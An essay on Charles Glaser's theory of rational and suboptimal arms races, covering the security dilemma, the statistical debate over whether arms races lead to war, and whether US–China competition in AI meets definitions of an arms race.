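# Charles Glaser on rational arms races, and whether US–China AI competition is an arms race

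## What an arms race is, and the older dispute over whether races cause war

An arms race is a military build-up by rival states, each arming in response to the other. The standard examples are the naval rivalry between Britain and Germany before the First World War and the nuclear competition between the United States and the Soviet Union. Scholars differ on how fast the two arsenals must grow to count as an arms race. In recent years politicians, executives and journalists have also applied the term to the competition between the United States and China in artificial intelligence (AI).

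The phrase "AI arms race" conflates whether US–China AI competition fits the definition of an arms race with whether one or both countries would do better to hold back. These questions are separate because two states can each be right to enter an arms race, and a competition can be reckless even if it doesn't meet the definition.

Charles Glaser's work is mainly about whether arms racing is a mistake. Glaser took degrees in physics before turning to international relations, and is a senior fellow in the Security Studies Program at MIT. He places his theory within defensive realism on his web page, *About Charles L. Glaser*. Defensive realism holds that states without a common government above them are often safer if they show restraint than if they seek ever more power. He joined a decades-old debate about races and war with his articles on arms races, which concern military forces.

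### The security dilemma

That argument starts from the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make another state less safe. The political scientist John Herz named it in 1950. He reasoned that groups with no higher authority over them have to fear attack from one another, so each gathers power to protect itself. The others then have more to fear and do the same, and the cycle can continue even if none of them wants to conquer another.

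In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), Robert Jervis worked out when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. A person can bar the windows and avoid dark streets without threatening anyone, but states often cannot protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade. When Germany built its own fleet before 1914, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told King Edward VII that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought this was half right. The German navy was an anti-British instrument, but the British overlooked that the Royal Navy could threaten Germany's colonies and trade in every quarrel. Good intentions do not remove the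 dilemma, because leaders who are content with the status quo cannot bind their successors.

Jervis identified two variables. One is the offense-defense balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, given technology and geography. It affects arms races by determining how much a state must spend to answer a rival's build-up. Suppose a rival spends $100 million on forces that could attack, and the state can restore its safety with $50 million of defenses. Each response is then smaller than the one before, and the build-up dies away. If restoring safety costs $120 million instead, every round is larger than the last. The balance also matters in a crisis, because a scare can turn into a war that neither government wanted if the side that strikes first gains a large advantage.

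Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist, had earlier put this kind of reaction into a pair of equations. With x and y as the arms levels of two states:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

Here k and l measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure how much cost restrains each state, and g and h stand for grievances that would lead each to arm whatever the other did. Arms levels settle down if the product kl is smaller than ab, and climb without limit if it is larger and both sides have grievances. A defensive advantage, in Jervis's sense, lowers k and l.

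The other variable is whether states can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Forts can protect a border but can't be used to invade, so a state that relies on them gains safety without threatening its neighbors. Its choice of forts also gives the neighbors some evidence of its aims, and if it later starts buying tanks, they have warning. Many weapons are harder to classify. Anti-aircraft missiles are used for defense, for example, but Egypt also needed them to cover the battlefield when it attacked Israel in 1973.

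Jervis combined the two variables into four "worlds":

| | Attack is easier than defense | Defense is easier than attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors, and arms races are likely | The dilemma persists, but states may be able to be secure at the same time |
| **Offensive and defensive forces differ** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can arm differently and get warning | Doubly stable |

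He placed nuclear weapons near the stable end. No state can defend its cities against them, but each can deter attack by keeping missiles that would survive a first strike. Submarine missiles suit this purpose especially well because they are of little use against the other side's submarines. Each side can then build as many as it likes without the other needing to respond, at least if governments do not treat the number of warheads as a measure of political will.

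James Fearon, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013), argues that war has been less frequent when the offense had the greater advantage. By his account, defense dominated in Europe from 1648 to 1789, yet wars were more common and on average bloodier then than in the nineteenth century, when the offense was stronger. Fearon's finding concerns wars, not build-ups, so Jervis could still be right about what drives arms races. But the claim that an offensive advantage makes war more frequent looks much less secure.

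### The spiral model and the deterrence model

The states discussed so far are what Glaser calls security-seeking, meaning that they want only to keep what they have. He calls a state greedy if it wants to expand even when it is safe. Jervis's distinction between status-quo powers and aggressors is nearly the same. It is often hard to tell the two kinds of state apart by their actions. In Jervis's example, the French government of 1799 sought no new conquests and wanted only to protect the Republic and the gains of the Revolution. It believed that only an offensive would achieve this, so it attacked, and its motive made no difference to its neighbors.

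Two older views of arms races grew out of this uncertainty. In the spiral model, one state's arming frightens another into arming too, which makes war more likely. A government that knows its own aims are peaceful tends to underestimate how threatening it looks, so it sees its neighbor's response as proof of hostility and arms again. Jervis wrote that leaders who do not understand the dilemma think money is the only cost of a build-up, and so suppose they can "play it safe" when in doubt by buying more weapons. Two states that both want peace can therefore end up at war, or at least with far worse relations than their real differences justify. Proponents of this model recommend restraint and attention to the other side's legitimate grievances.

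The deterrence model assumes a greedy opponent that looks for weakness and will attack or make demands if its target fails to arm. Weapons keep the peace by making aggression less worthwhile, as in the Roman maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. The model's supporters often cite Britain in the 1930s, when British leaders were disposed to think that Hitler wanted only to correct limited grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. Jervis, who did more than anyone to spread the idea of the security dilemma, writes that British policy was well designed for a Germany content with the status quo, but that it "helped destroy Europe" because Hitler's Germany was not.

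The two sides disagree about which kind of opponent a state is facing, not necessarily about how either process works. A policy that suits one kind of opponent can be disastrous with the other. In a 1958 essay, reprinted in 1987, Samuel Huntington asked when arms races lead to war and when they take its place. Two decades after the essay first appeared, political scientists tried to answer that question with quantitative data.

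### The statistical dispute

Michael Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. For each dispute, he estimated how fast each country's military spending had been growing beforehand and multiplied the two rates to get an index of arms racing. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 escalated to war, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Wallace concluded that arms races are at the very least an "early warning indicator" and may well play a central role in escalation. He also discussed what this implied for the American debate over SALT II, a treaty to limit nuclear arms. His result drew much criticism.

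James Morrow (1989), in *A Twist of Truth*, set out two objections that Erich Weede and Michael Altfeld had raised to Wallace's coding. First, the index may mislead because it is a product, which can be high when one country is arming very fast and the other hardly at all. Growth of 20 percent against 1 percent gives a higher score than 4 percent against 4. Second, Wallace split wars among many states into pairs, so the First World War is counted several times, as Germany against Russia, Germany against France and so on, although the decisions that produced those pairs were not independent. The world wars supply most of the support for Wallace's finding, as the political scientist Steven Miller points out in *simple tests for arms races war* (2025). Wallace replied to both Weede and Altfeld.

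Paul Diehl tried to replicate Wallace's study in *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983), using major-power disputes from 1816 to 1970. He changed the coding and required a build-up on both sides, and the effect almost vanished. Almost 77 percent of the wars had no arms competition before them. A quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with roughly one in eight of those with no race, so even Diehl's figures slightly support Wallace. But that quarter was 3 disputes out of 12, by Morrow's count, which is a small sample for any conclusion. Mike Horn, with a third index, found that 9 of 15 six-year races ended in war.

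Later studies with larger samples have again found an association, though a more modest one. Susan Sample's *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997) tested the competing measures on the competing lists of disputes and found a positive and significant relationship in every combination. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars made no substantial difference. In one test using Diehl's measure, 14 of 53 disputes that followed an arms race became wars (26 percent), compared with 17 of 204 others (8 percent). If races and wars were unrelated, a gap that large would occur by chance about three times in ten thousand. Miller repeated the exercise with newer data on confrontations between rivals and found 20 wars in 95 cases after a mutual build-up (21 percent) and 180 in 2,229 cases without one (8 percent), though he warns that his measure of build-ups is still provisional.

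Disputes do seem to escalate more often after an arms race, perhaps two or three times as often, though most of them still end without war. It is less clear how much this counts against the deterrence model. Morrow notes that Wallace looked only at rivals who had already reached a serious dispute, and so would miss any race that never produced one. Arming may have kept the peace in those cases. Wallace's data can therefore support what Morrow calls the "tinderbox hypothesis," that after a race a small incident can start a war, but they cannot show whether races make war more likely overall.

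Mark Crescenzi and Paul Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, responded to Sample by asking for tests of whether the link between arms races and war is direct, indirect or spurious. Morrow proposed a direct link, in which a race causes swings in military superiority and the side temporarily ahead has a motive to fight before its advantage passes. An indirect link might run through domestic politics, where a build-up strengthens hardliners, who then close off peaceful ways out. John Vasquez's "steps to war" approach, in which Miller trained, includes a process of this sort. The link would be spurious if a quarrel over territory, or one state's ambition to expand, produced both the race and the war. In the 1930s, for example, Germany armed under a leader bent on conquest, and Britain armed in reply. A data set can record that as a race followed by a war, but hardly anyone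 thinks less British arming would have kept the peace.

Toby Rider, Michael Findley and Paul Diehl gave the last possibility more weight in *Just Part of the Game?* (2011), where they found that arms races cluster in long rivalries. Long-standing rivals have plenty of other reasons to fight, so the rivalry may cause some of the danger that earlier researchers attributed to the race. Researchers still disagree about whether races add to that danger or are mostly a symptom of it.

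The difficulty is more serious for anyone who wants to use these figures to decide whether a state should arm. Suppose some states face a greedy rival and run a 20 percent risk of war if they arm and a 40 percent risk if they do not. They arm, and 20 percent of them end up at war. Other states have milder quarrels and do not arm, and 8 percent of them end up at war. A researcher who compares the two groups will find that arming goes with more than double the risk of war, even though it halved the risk for the states that armed. To judge whether a state should have armed, one has to compare arming with that state's other options. Glaser starts with that comparison in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), where he asks whether a build-up was the state's best way to achieve security and protect its other vital interests.

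## Glaser's argument: a race does harm of its own only when arming was a mistake

In a 2000 review article, Glaser divided the causes of arms races according to whether arming was a state's best option. External causes are everything that makes it the best option, which can include a new technology or a shift in relative power as well as a threat from another state. Political scientists had tended to equate external causes with threats from other states. Internal causes are factors inside the state that lead it to choose a worse policy than it had available, as when a navy and its suppliers push through a fleet that makes the country less safe.

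If arming was a state's best option, no alternative would have left it better off, so the danger it still faces comes from its situation and the race has "no consequences of its own." If domestic interests pushed the state into arming when restraint would have served it better, the race did harm, measured by how much worse off the state is than it would have been with restraint.

Glaser takes a state's motives as given, so calling its arming rational does not mean approving of it. A greedy state may arm rationally in order to conquer. He also judges each state separately. For example, Britain may have been right to respond to a German naval buildup that was itself a mistake.

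In his 2004 article, Glaser accepts that a rational build-up may provoke a war. He argues that arming can still be the best policy, even if war follows, because the state would have been worse off without the weapons. He defines suboptimal arming as a state's decision to build that is "poorly matched to its security environment" (quoted in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022). Races that involve such arming make war "unnecessarily likely" because the mistake adds to the existing risk of war.

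### What arming and restraint tell a rival

In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Glaser noticed that Jervis had not quite explained why a state becomes less safe when a rival matches its build-up. The rival's response takes away the security the state gained, but that only leaves the state poorer and as safe as it was before. Part of the answer is political, because the rival may conclude from the build-up that the state is greedy, feel less secure, and become readier to arm again or to seize territory for protection.

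Jervis had suggested that states assume the worst because they cannot infer a rival's motives from its weapons. Glaser thought this logically flawed. If peaceful and greedy states would both have armed, a state's build-up gives its rival no information about its motives, so the rival's estimate of them should not change. Drawing on Andrew Kydd's work in game theory, he argued that rational states can still spiral into deeper mistrust if the rival thinks the arming state might already have felt safe, because a safe and peaceful state would have had less reason to arm.

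For example, suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be greedy or security-seeking, and is sure that a greedy A would arm. If a security-seeking A would also be sure to arm, B learns nothing about A's motives from seeing it arm. But if a security-seeking A would arm only half the time, then seeing A arm should raise B's estimate that A is greedy from one half to two thirds, without any bias or panic on B's part.

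The type of weapon is evidence too, but not conclusive. Glaser lists several reasons why a state that wants only security might buy offensive forces. Offense may have a great advantage over defense. The state may also have distant allies to protect, expect to need to retake land lost at the start of a war, or believe that the threat of a counterattack will deter war.

In *Interpreting the Actions of Giants*, an essay on his 2010 book, Glaser explains that a state can show it is not motivated by greed if it reciprocates cooperation when it could have built up its arms. This restraint is convincing only to the extent that a greedy state would have lost something by doing the same, since a greedy state may also hold back for a while to put its rival off guard.

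A government considering restraint therefore has to ask how likely the rival is to reciprocate and how badly off it would be itself if the rival does not. The risk is modest if the rival is probably a security-seeker, and much greater if it is a greedy state. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, gives deterrence as the standard prescription for dealing with greedy states. Both sides most need reassurance when offense has the advantage, but restraint is also more dangerous then, whatever the rival's motives, because even a short lag in arms could be fatal.

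### When a security-seeking state should race

Glaser's 2010 book, *Rational Theory of International Politics*, describes three situations in which racing can be the best choice for a security-seeking state.

One is an offensive advantage. A modest lead in forces may then be enough for conquest, so the state cannot safely let its rival get ahead and plan to catch up later. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager (2024) uses a formal model to argue that a greater offensive advantage can lead to better outcomes overall under certain conditions. This complicates the view that the world is always safer when defense has the advantage, but a state that cannot change the balance may still have to arm.

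Another is decline relative to a rising adversary. A declining state that waits will have to compete later on worse terms, possibly against leaders with different aims. Decline matters less if the weaker state can still defend itself, for example because an ocean separates it from its adversary or because its nuclear forces could retaliate after an attack.

In the remaining situation, new technology makes existing weapons obsolete and wipes out the leader's advantage. When Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, older battleships lost much of their value, and Britain had more of them than any other country. A leader in that position has to build the new weapon just to keep the security it had, while its rival sees its best chance in years to catch up.

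### A worked example

The following example shows how the parts of Glaser's argument fit together, though it is not his model. State A wants only security. Its chance of remaining secure is 0.90 if neither A nor B arms, 0.85 if both arm, and 0.60 if only B arms. B will always arm if A does, and A estimates a probability p that B will arm even if A does not.

If A arms, its chance is 0.85. If A holds back, its chance is

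0.90(1 − p) + 0.60p = 0.90 − 0.30p

Restraint is better if 0.90 − 0.30p is greater than 0.85, which means that p must be below 1/6. A should therefore arm if it sees as much as a one-in-five chance that B will take advantage of it. The threshold depends heavily on how exposed A would be:

| A's chance if only B arms | Restraint is better if p is below |
|---|---|
| 0.80 (defense favored) | 1/2 |
| 0.60 | 1/6 |
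| 0.40 (offense favored) | 1/10 |

In the middle row, A has a 0.85 chance of staying secure when both states arm. If p is 0.30, restraint would give A a chance of 0.81, so arming is rational and the race does A no harm of its own. If p is 0.10, restraint would give A a chance of 0.87, so arming lowers A's security by two percentage points. In both cases, an observer would see two states arming and A with the same chance of staying secure. The studies of disputes and escalation could not distinguish these cases.

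The example leaves out money and assumes that A chooses only once. Its figures understate the value of restraint if restraint now makes B less suspicious later.

### Glaser's historical cases

The 2004 article applies the test to the German navy from 1898, the German army from 1912 to 1914, the Japanese and American navies between the world wars, and the American nuclear arsenal. Thomas Pankratz, who reviewed the article for the Austrian Ministry of Defence, called it surprising that nearly all the states had harmed their own security by arming. Glaser repeats three of these verdicts in his essay on the 2010 book, where he condemns the German naval program, the Japanese naval program of the 1930s and the American move to missiles with multiple warheads. He argues that each build-up reduced the state's security and that the state had better alternatives.

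The German navy is the clearest case of arming by mistake. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Making of a Naval Race*, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz designed the fleet to deter Britain and to coerce it into accepting Germany as an equal global empire. Britain instead outbuilt Germany and settled its quarrels with France and Russia, so the program achieved neither German security nor Tirpitz's larger ambition. Germany could have built fewer battleships without a treaty, which would have left Britain with fewer ships to counter. The two governments never agreed on limits, a failure that Maurer (1997), in *Arms Control and the Anglo-German Naval Race before World War I*, traces to incompatible aims: Britain wanted to remove the naval threat to its security, and Germany wanted a powerful battle fleet.

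The German army's expansion was more plausibly rational, at least by the conditions in the 2010 book. The military spending of the six European great powers rose by about half between 1908 and 1913, and German leaders expected Russia to keep growing stronger. A larger army may have been the best option Germany had left by 1912. But Germany's naval program had helped create the coalition that the army now had to face, so expanding the army could have been rational at the time and still be part of the harm done by an earlier mistake.

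Japan in the 1930s was racing a country with far more industry. Glaser treats power partly as the capacity to win an arms race, and Japan could expect to lose this one. It also had an alternative to racing. In 1930 the United States, Britain and Japan had agreed in London on limits that included heavy cruisers. Such limits restrained the country that could build the most, and Japan gave up that protection when the treaty system collapsed. Whether the American naval buildup was a mistake depends largely on what the United States needed a fleet to do. Defending its own side of the Pacific took fewer ships than fighting on the far side, and would have threatened Japan less.

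The nuclear case concerns missiles that carry several warheads, which the United States began to deploy in the 1970s. One such missile can destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, so the side that fires first gains an advantage it would not have if each missile carried a single warhead. The Soviet Union then deployed its own, which put American land-based missiles at greater risk. The case against deploying them is strongest if one accepts the theory of the nuclear revolution, which holds that extra weapons add little once both sides can retaliate after any attack. But in H-Diplo's *Roundtable XXIII-11* (2021), Vipin Narang called Brendan Green's *The Revolution that Failed* "a devastating strike" on that theory. If nuclear advantages did matter to the Cold War, Glaser's case against these missiles needs more support than the theory can give it.

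### Hindsight and reckless rivals

John Mearsheimer, who believes that states are often right to seek more power, reads the same history differently in *Realists as Idealists* (2011). He often thinks that the states defensive realists call reckless calculated sensibly but were wrong about how things would turn out. If he is right, Glaser may be condemning states for bad luck.

In principle, the theory judges a state by what it could know when it chose. If A holds back when p is 0.10 and B arms anyway, A was unlucky but not mistaken. A mistaken choice can also turn out well. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article warns that fears of falling behind in a technology have often been overblown, but adds that not all mistaken sprints are suboptimal or dangerous.

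It is hard to keep hindsight out of these judgments, because they rest on counterfactuals and anyone who knows what happened in 1914 will struggle to estimate p for 1898. The best safeguard is to look for evidence that the government had at the time. Germany could see that Britain, an island that depended on its shipping, was always likely to respond to a large fleet across the North Sea. The verdict on Tirpitz is therefore more secure than one that depends on secret information about an opponent's plans.

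Nearly every state Glaser examined failed the test, but that failure rate should not be generalized to all arms races. His cases include some of the most notorious races of the century, and a build-up that kept a country safe is less likely to become famous. Pankratz also doubts how far historical examples can guide present policy, since they involve roughly equal great powers and are of little use to small and medium-sized states.

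Mearsheimer draws a more damaging conclusion from the failures. He argues that if great powers so often behave recklessly, a state that follows Glaser's advice cannot count on deterring them or on allies arriving in time. It should therefore try to become as powerful as it can, and may even have to consider preventive war. He quotes Glaser's statement that the theory prescribes strategy for a state "facing a rational adversary."

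Glaser's best reply is that p can include the chance that a rival is reckless. B may arm even if A shows restraint, either because B is greedy or because its politics are dysfunctional, and A should arm in either case if the probability is high enough. This reply preserves Glaser's logic but makes his theory somewhat less optimistic, since restraint is seldom the best policy in a world full of reckless states. But Mearsheimer acknowledges that his own remedy has a drawback, because reckless states may feel more threatened by a rival's bid for power and become more aggressive. In the example, that would lower the 0.85 that A gets from arming and make restraint more attractive again.

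Mearsheimer also denies that the offense-defense balance is a useful concept. If nobody can estimate it, nobody can tell which row of the table a state is in. But analysts have rough measures, such as the force ratio an attacker needs to win, and they can observe distance and survivable nuclear forces fairly easily. A rough measure is enough when p is far from the threshold. If p is 0.05, restraint is better in every row, and if p is 0.60, arming is better in every row. When p is between 1/10 and 1/2, the answer depends on the balance, and the evidence can't support a confident verdict of "rational" or "suboptimal".

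### A costly race in which nobody makes a mistake

James Fearon's work raises a different doubt, about whether a rational race is as harmless as "no consequences" suggests. *Arming and Arms Races* (Fearon 2011) models two identical states that decide in each period whether to buy a unit of arms and then whether to attack. Weapons accumulate. An attack succeeds if the attacker has at least m times as many weapons as the defender, where m is greater than 1, so a higher m favors the defense. Each state knows exactly what the other wants. Each values the other's territory enough to take it if victory is certain, so neither is a pure security-seeker.

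The two states start with no weapons, so if only one built, it could conquer the other at once. Both therefore build until one extra unit would not be enough to win. If an attacker needs m times the defender's forces to win, each state stops at the smallest whole number of units greater than 1/(m − 1). Each buys one unit when m is 3, three when m is 1.5, and eleven when m is 1.1. As m approaches 1, the number of units grows without limit.

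No war breaks out along this path, and the two states end as evenly matched as they began, but poorer. In a fuller version, where the outcome of a war depends on chance, the states may fight at the start because building up to a stable level would cost too much. Fearon also examines a greedy state facing a security-seeker. War is possible in this case but not very likely. The security-seeker arms more on average, so it is risky to infer a state's motives from the size of its arsenal.

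Each state in the model does the best it can, given what the other will do, so by Glaser's test neither is making a mistake and the race has no consequences of its own. Yet both would be better off if they could bind themselves not to build. A model from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI produces a similar result through a different mechanism. Its rational states copy one another's decisions and can end up in a costly race even though their combined private information favored not racing.

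Glaser's phrase is therefore true because he compares the race with holding back alone. In the worked example, when p is 0.30, a rational race leaves A no worse off than holding back alone would, but five percentage points worse off than if both sides held back. Glaser's comparison is the right one for advising a single government, which cannot choose its rival's policy. But it does not show that nothing was lost, or that the two governments had nothing to negotiate about.

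Glaser can accept this without giving up his theory, because he attributes the loss to the lack of any authority that could enforce a promise of restraint. His test also counts arms control among a state's options, so racing may have been suboptimal if the state could have had an agreement it was able to verify. In Fearon's fuller model, states need fewer weapons to reach stability when they are better at detecting a rival's sudden build-up. Better inspection can therefore make restraint the best policy for states that would otherwise have been right to race.

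## Does US–China AI competition fit the definition? Scharre and those who disagree

Paul Scharre denies that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. He is a former Army Ranger who led the Pentagon team behind the US military's first policy on autonomous weapons, and he now works at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) begins by comparing AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank, because it is a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every industry.

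Scharre accepts that countries may be racing to adopt AI, which he calls a technology race, and he expects the larger long-term gains to come from civilian uses. He thinks the stakes are high. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, but rose by only 7 percent in Russia. Europe's industrial lead later gave it military power, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land. Scharre also quotes Heather Roff, who wrote in 2019 that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries."

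Scharre's point that AI is a general-purpose technology can't settle whether the competition is an arms race. Steam power and steel were general-purpose technologies too, and Britain and Germany raced each other in battleships that depended on both. Scharre therefore needs a separate argument about military uses of AI, and he bases it on spending.

### The spending test

Scharre takes his definition from Michael Wallace's 1979 study of disputes and escalation. Wallace required "abnormal rates of growth" in the military spending of two or more countries at the same time. The growth had to result from their rivalry rather than domestic causes, and the countries had to have closely linked foreign and defense policies and roughly comparable capabilities. Military spending normally grew 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew more than 10 percent, and sometimes as much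 as 20 to 25 percent.

Scharre thinks the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about rivalry and capabilities, but he says military AI does not meet the condition about spending. Bloomberg Government found about $5 billion for AI research and development in the US defense budget for fiscal year 2020, or 0.7 percent of a total above $700 billion.

He repeated the argument in an October 2025 interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, putting AI's share at about 1 percent and calling the situation an "adoption competition." He said that leading American and Chinese laboratories might be six to twelve months apart, but that the US military was at least five years behind the frontier in using AI. A small laboratory lead would then matter much less than finding good ways to use the technology.

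AI's low share of the Pentagon's budget can't rule out a race in AI. Scharre's figure is AI's share of one year's budget, whereas Wallace's threshold applies to growth in total military spending. If the Pentagon had doubled its $5 billion in AI spending the next year, the total would have grown by only 0.7 percent, so Wallace's measure probably wouldn't detect a race in AI either.

Wallace meant the threshold to apply to whole budgets. The US request for fiscal year 2027 is about 42 percent above the 2026 level, according to the *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) from the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. But the department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) shows that $350 billion of the $1.45 trillion requested is "mandatory" money, which Congress would have to approve through a separate procedure called reconciliation.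 Without that money, the request is only about 8 percent above the 2026 total.

Congress may not provide the extra money. Oliverio (2026) reported in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that in October 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, was still seeking $50 billion in reconciliation funds for autonomous and robotic systems. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion in regular funding. The committee calls this the largest such sum in American history, adjusted for inflation, but it is 3.22 percent of GDP, well below the Cold War average.

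China's defense budget grew 7 percent in 2026, after growing 7.2 percent in each of the three previous years, according to RTHK's *China's defence budget growth slows to 7pc* (2026). AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026) puts the total at $276.8 billion.

| Budget | Growth before inflation | Above Wallace's 10 percent? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, full 2027 request | about 42 percent | Yes |
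| United States, 2027 request without the mandatory money | about 8 percent | No |
| China, 2026 | 7 percent | No |

Wallace's definition requires fast growth on both sides, so these figures don't meet it even if Congress approves the full US request. China's official budget may leave out some military spending, but the missing part would have to grow very quickly to change the result. If it made up a quarter of the true total, it would need to grow by about 19 percent a year to bring overall growth to 10 percent.

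The American increase is not purely a response to China either. The request includes $113 billion in mandatory funding for the defense industrial base, which the department connects to reviving American industry. The Senate committee lists Russia, Iran and North Korea as threats alongside China, and it says American operations in 2026 revealed a shortage of munitions.

The threshold itself is open to question, however. The European great powers' build-up from 1908 to 1913 averaged only a little over 8 percent a year, though individual countries differed. A rule that comes so close to excluding the years before the First World War shouldn't be applied mechanically to China's 7 percent.

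Spending on military AI may be growing much faster than either total. The law firm Greenberg Traurig finds $58.5 billion for AI and joint command and control in the 2027 request, or 4 percent of the whole. Of this, $46 billion is mandatory money spread over several years for a "sovereign AI arsenal," the request's term. The remaining $12.5 billion would be at most about 1 percent of the regular budget, close to the share Scharre gave in 2025. AI and joint command and control is a broader category than Bloomberg's, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

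The most extreme increase is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a small Pentagon office that tests drones and the software that coordinates them. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the office received $225.9 million in 2026 and that the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for 2027, only $1 billion of it in the base budget. Even that $1 billion would more than quadruple the office's funding. China doesn't publish a comparable figure for military AI, so public budgets can't show whether its spending is growing too.

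### The case for calling it a race

Most AI spending is private, and Scharre anticipated the objection that he should have counted it. He replied that counting it would raise the total but weaken the case for the word "arms," since most of the money doesn't go into weapons.

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years, or $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion a year. The total US defense request for 2027 falls within that annual range.

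Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this investment might count, in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). They argue that civilian and military uses of AI are virtually indistinguishable. An army could use a network of crop-monitoring drones for reconnaissance or strikes after small adjustments, and Vaynman and Volpe think AI could cut the conversion time from months to hours. Britain's shipyards before 1914 also had military value, but they needed a year or more to build a battleship. If AI systems can change roles as quickly as Vaynman and Volpe think they could, a large civilian AI industry is closer to a reserve of weapons than those shipyards were.

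Even so, most of this private money is spent in expectation of profit, not in response to a rival state. Much of it would probably be spent even if China had no army. Ferguson himself describes two "barely controlled" races, one among a handful of companies and the other between the two superpowers.

His evidence counts more strongly against the claim that AI is not a weapon. Anthropic's model Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to go from ordinary access to full control of a machine. A system that can do this is much more like a weapon than electricity is.

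In *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, Pascal and Hwang (2019) wrote that AI was not a strategic weapon and would, for the foreseeable future, only improve existing military systems incrementally. That forecast now looks dated, at least for cyber operations. They also objected that nobody could say what "winning" in AI would mean. This is still true, but the naval race before 1914 had no defined endpoint either.

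Scharre's point about slow adoption may not remain true. Ferguson quotes press reports that American forces used Anthropic's Claude with Palantir's Maven targeting system in the war against Iran, where the Pentagon says it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days. Ferguson thinks such reports almost certainly exaggerate AI's importance. But Shyam Sankar of Palantir wants the military to deploy new models within 30 days of release. If the military did so, a rival's lead of six to twelve months could matter a great deal.

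Scharre acknowledges that other definitions of an arms race have no spending threshold, though he says unusually rapid growth in spending or forces is a common criterion. In his essay, Huntington distinguished quantitative races, in which rivals build more of the same weapons, from qualitative races, in which they keep replacing their weapons with better ones. Competition in military AI looks more like a qualitative race, since better software can make existing forces more effective without much change in the budget.

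Vaynman and Volpe use "AI Arms Race" in the title of their chapter and describe the United States and China as already racing in civilian and military uses of AI. But they agree with Scharre that AI is an enabling technology, not a stand-alone superweapon. Their concern is how states will use it to improve the weapons they already have. Scharre comes close to this view when he warns of an "arms race in speed," a phrase he justifies by comparing it to how predators and prey evolve in response to each other.

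The military part of the competition may therefore well be an arms race by a qualitative definition, provided each side is responding to the other. The American side is easy to document, since the Trump administration's stated aim is global AI dominance and the president talks openly of leading China. Ferguson's evidence for the Chinese side is weaker. He cites an article in which Chen Yixin, China's state security chief, calls for more research into the risks of frontier technologies and for special protection of strategic assets. Ferguson takes this as a sign of rational fear, but it doesn't show that China is matching an American build-up.

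### A security dilemma without an arms race

Scharre himself calls the situation a security dilemma, and he uses Glaser to explain what is wrong with it. He draws on Glaser's 1997 article to argue that making a rival less safe can be useful, since it may deter aggression or produce a more favorable balance of power, and that the trouble comes from the rival's reaction. He also cites the 2004 article's distinction between rational and suboptimal arming, but he doesn't apply it to either country's AI programs. Instead, he describes two ways military competition in AI could leave both countries worse off, even at low levels of spending.

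Scharre fears that war could become too fast for people to control. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 what the United States should do if its competitors handed decisions to machines that were faster, even if the decisions were bad. A state that kept people in charge might lose, so each side has a reason to automate more. High-speed trading has contributed to "flash crashes" in financial markets. Regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices move too quickly, but no regulator can halt a war. As in Fearon's model, both states may lose even if each makes reasonable choices, but here they lose control over escalation as well as money.

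Scharre also warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which armed forces field AI systems before testing them properly. His main example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The example shows that armed forces do take shortcuts, but the program manager blamed a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Glaser would class such pressure as an internal cause, and it could lead to unsafe AI even without Chinese competition. Scharre claims that competition would make the pressure worse.

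He thinks talk of a race also adds to this pressure. In *Killer Apps* (Foreign Affairs, 2019), he argued that the real danger for each country was that "the perception of a race" would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, not that the country would fall behind. His 2021 article advises governments to avoid claims of an "AI arms race" for this reason. Pascal and Hwang call the framing counterproductive for a different reason, arguing that it makes the two countries less willing to share data and software for problems such as climate change and pandemics.

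The mechanism Scharre describes is plausible, but he offers no case in which race rhetoric caused a government to skip tests of an AI system. He also recognizes that officials have a reason to use such language, since they are trying to speed up a slow bureaucracy. Whether the rhetoric is harmful has no bearing on whether "arms race" is an accurate description.

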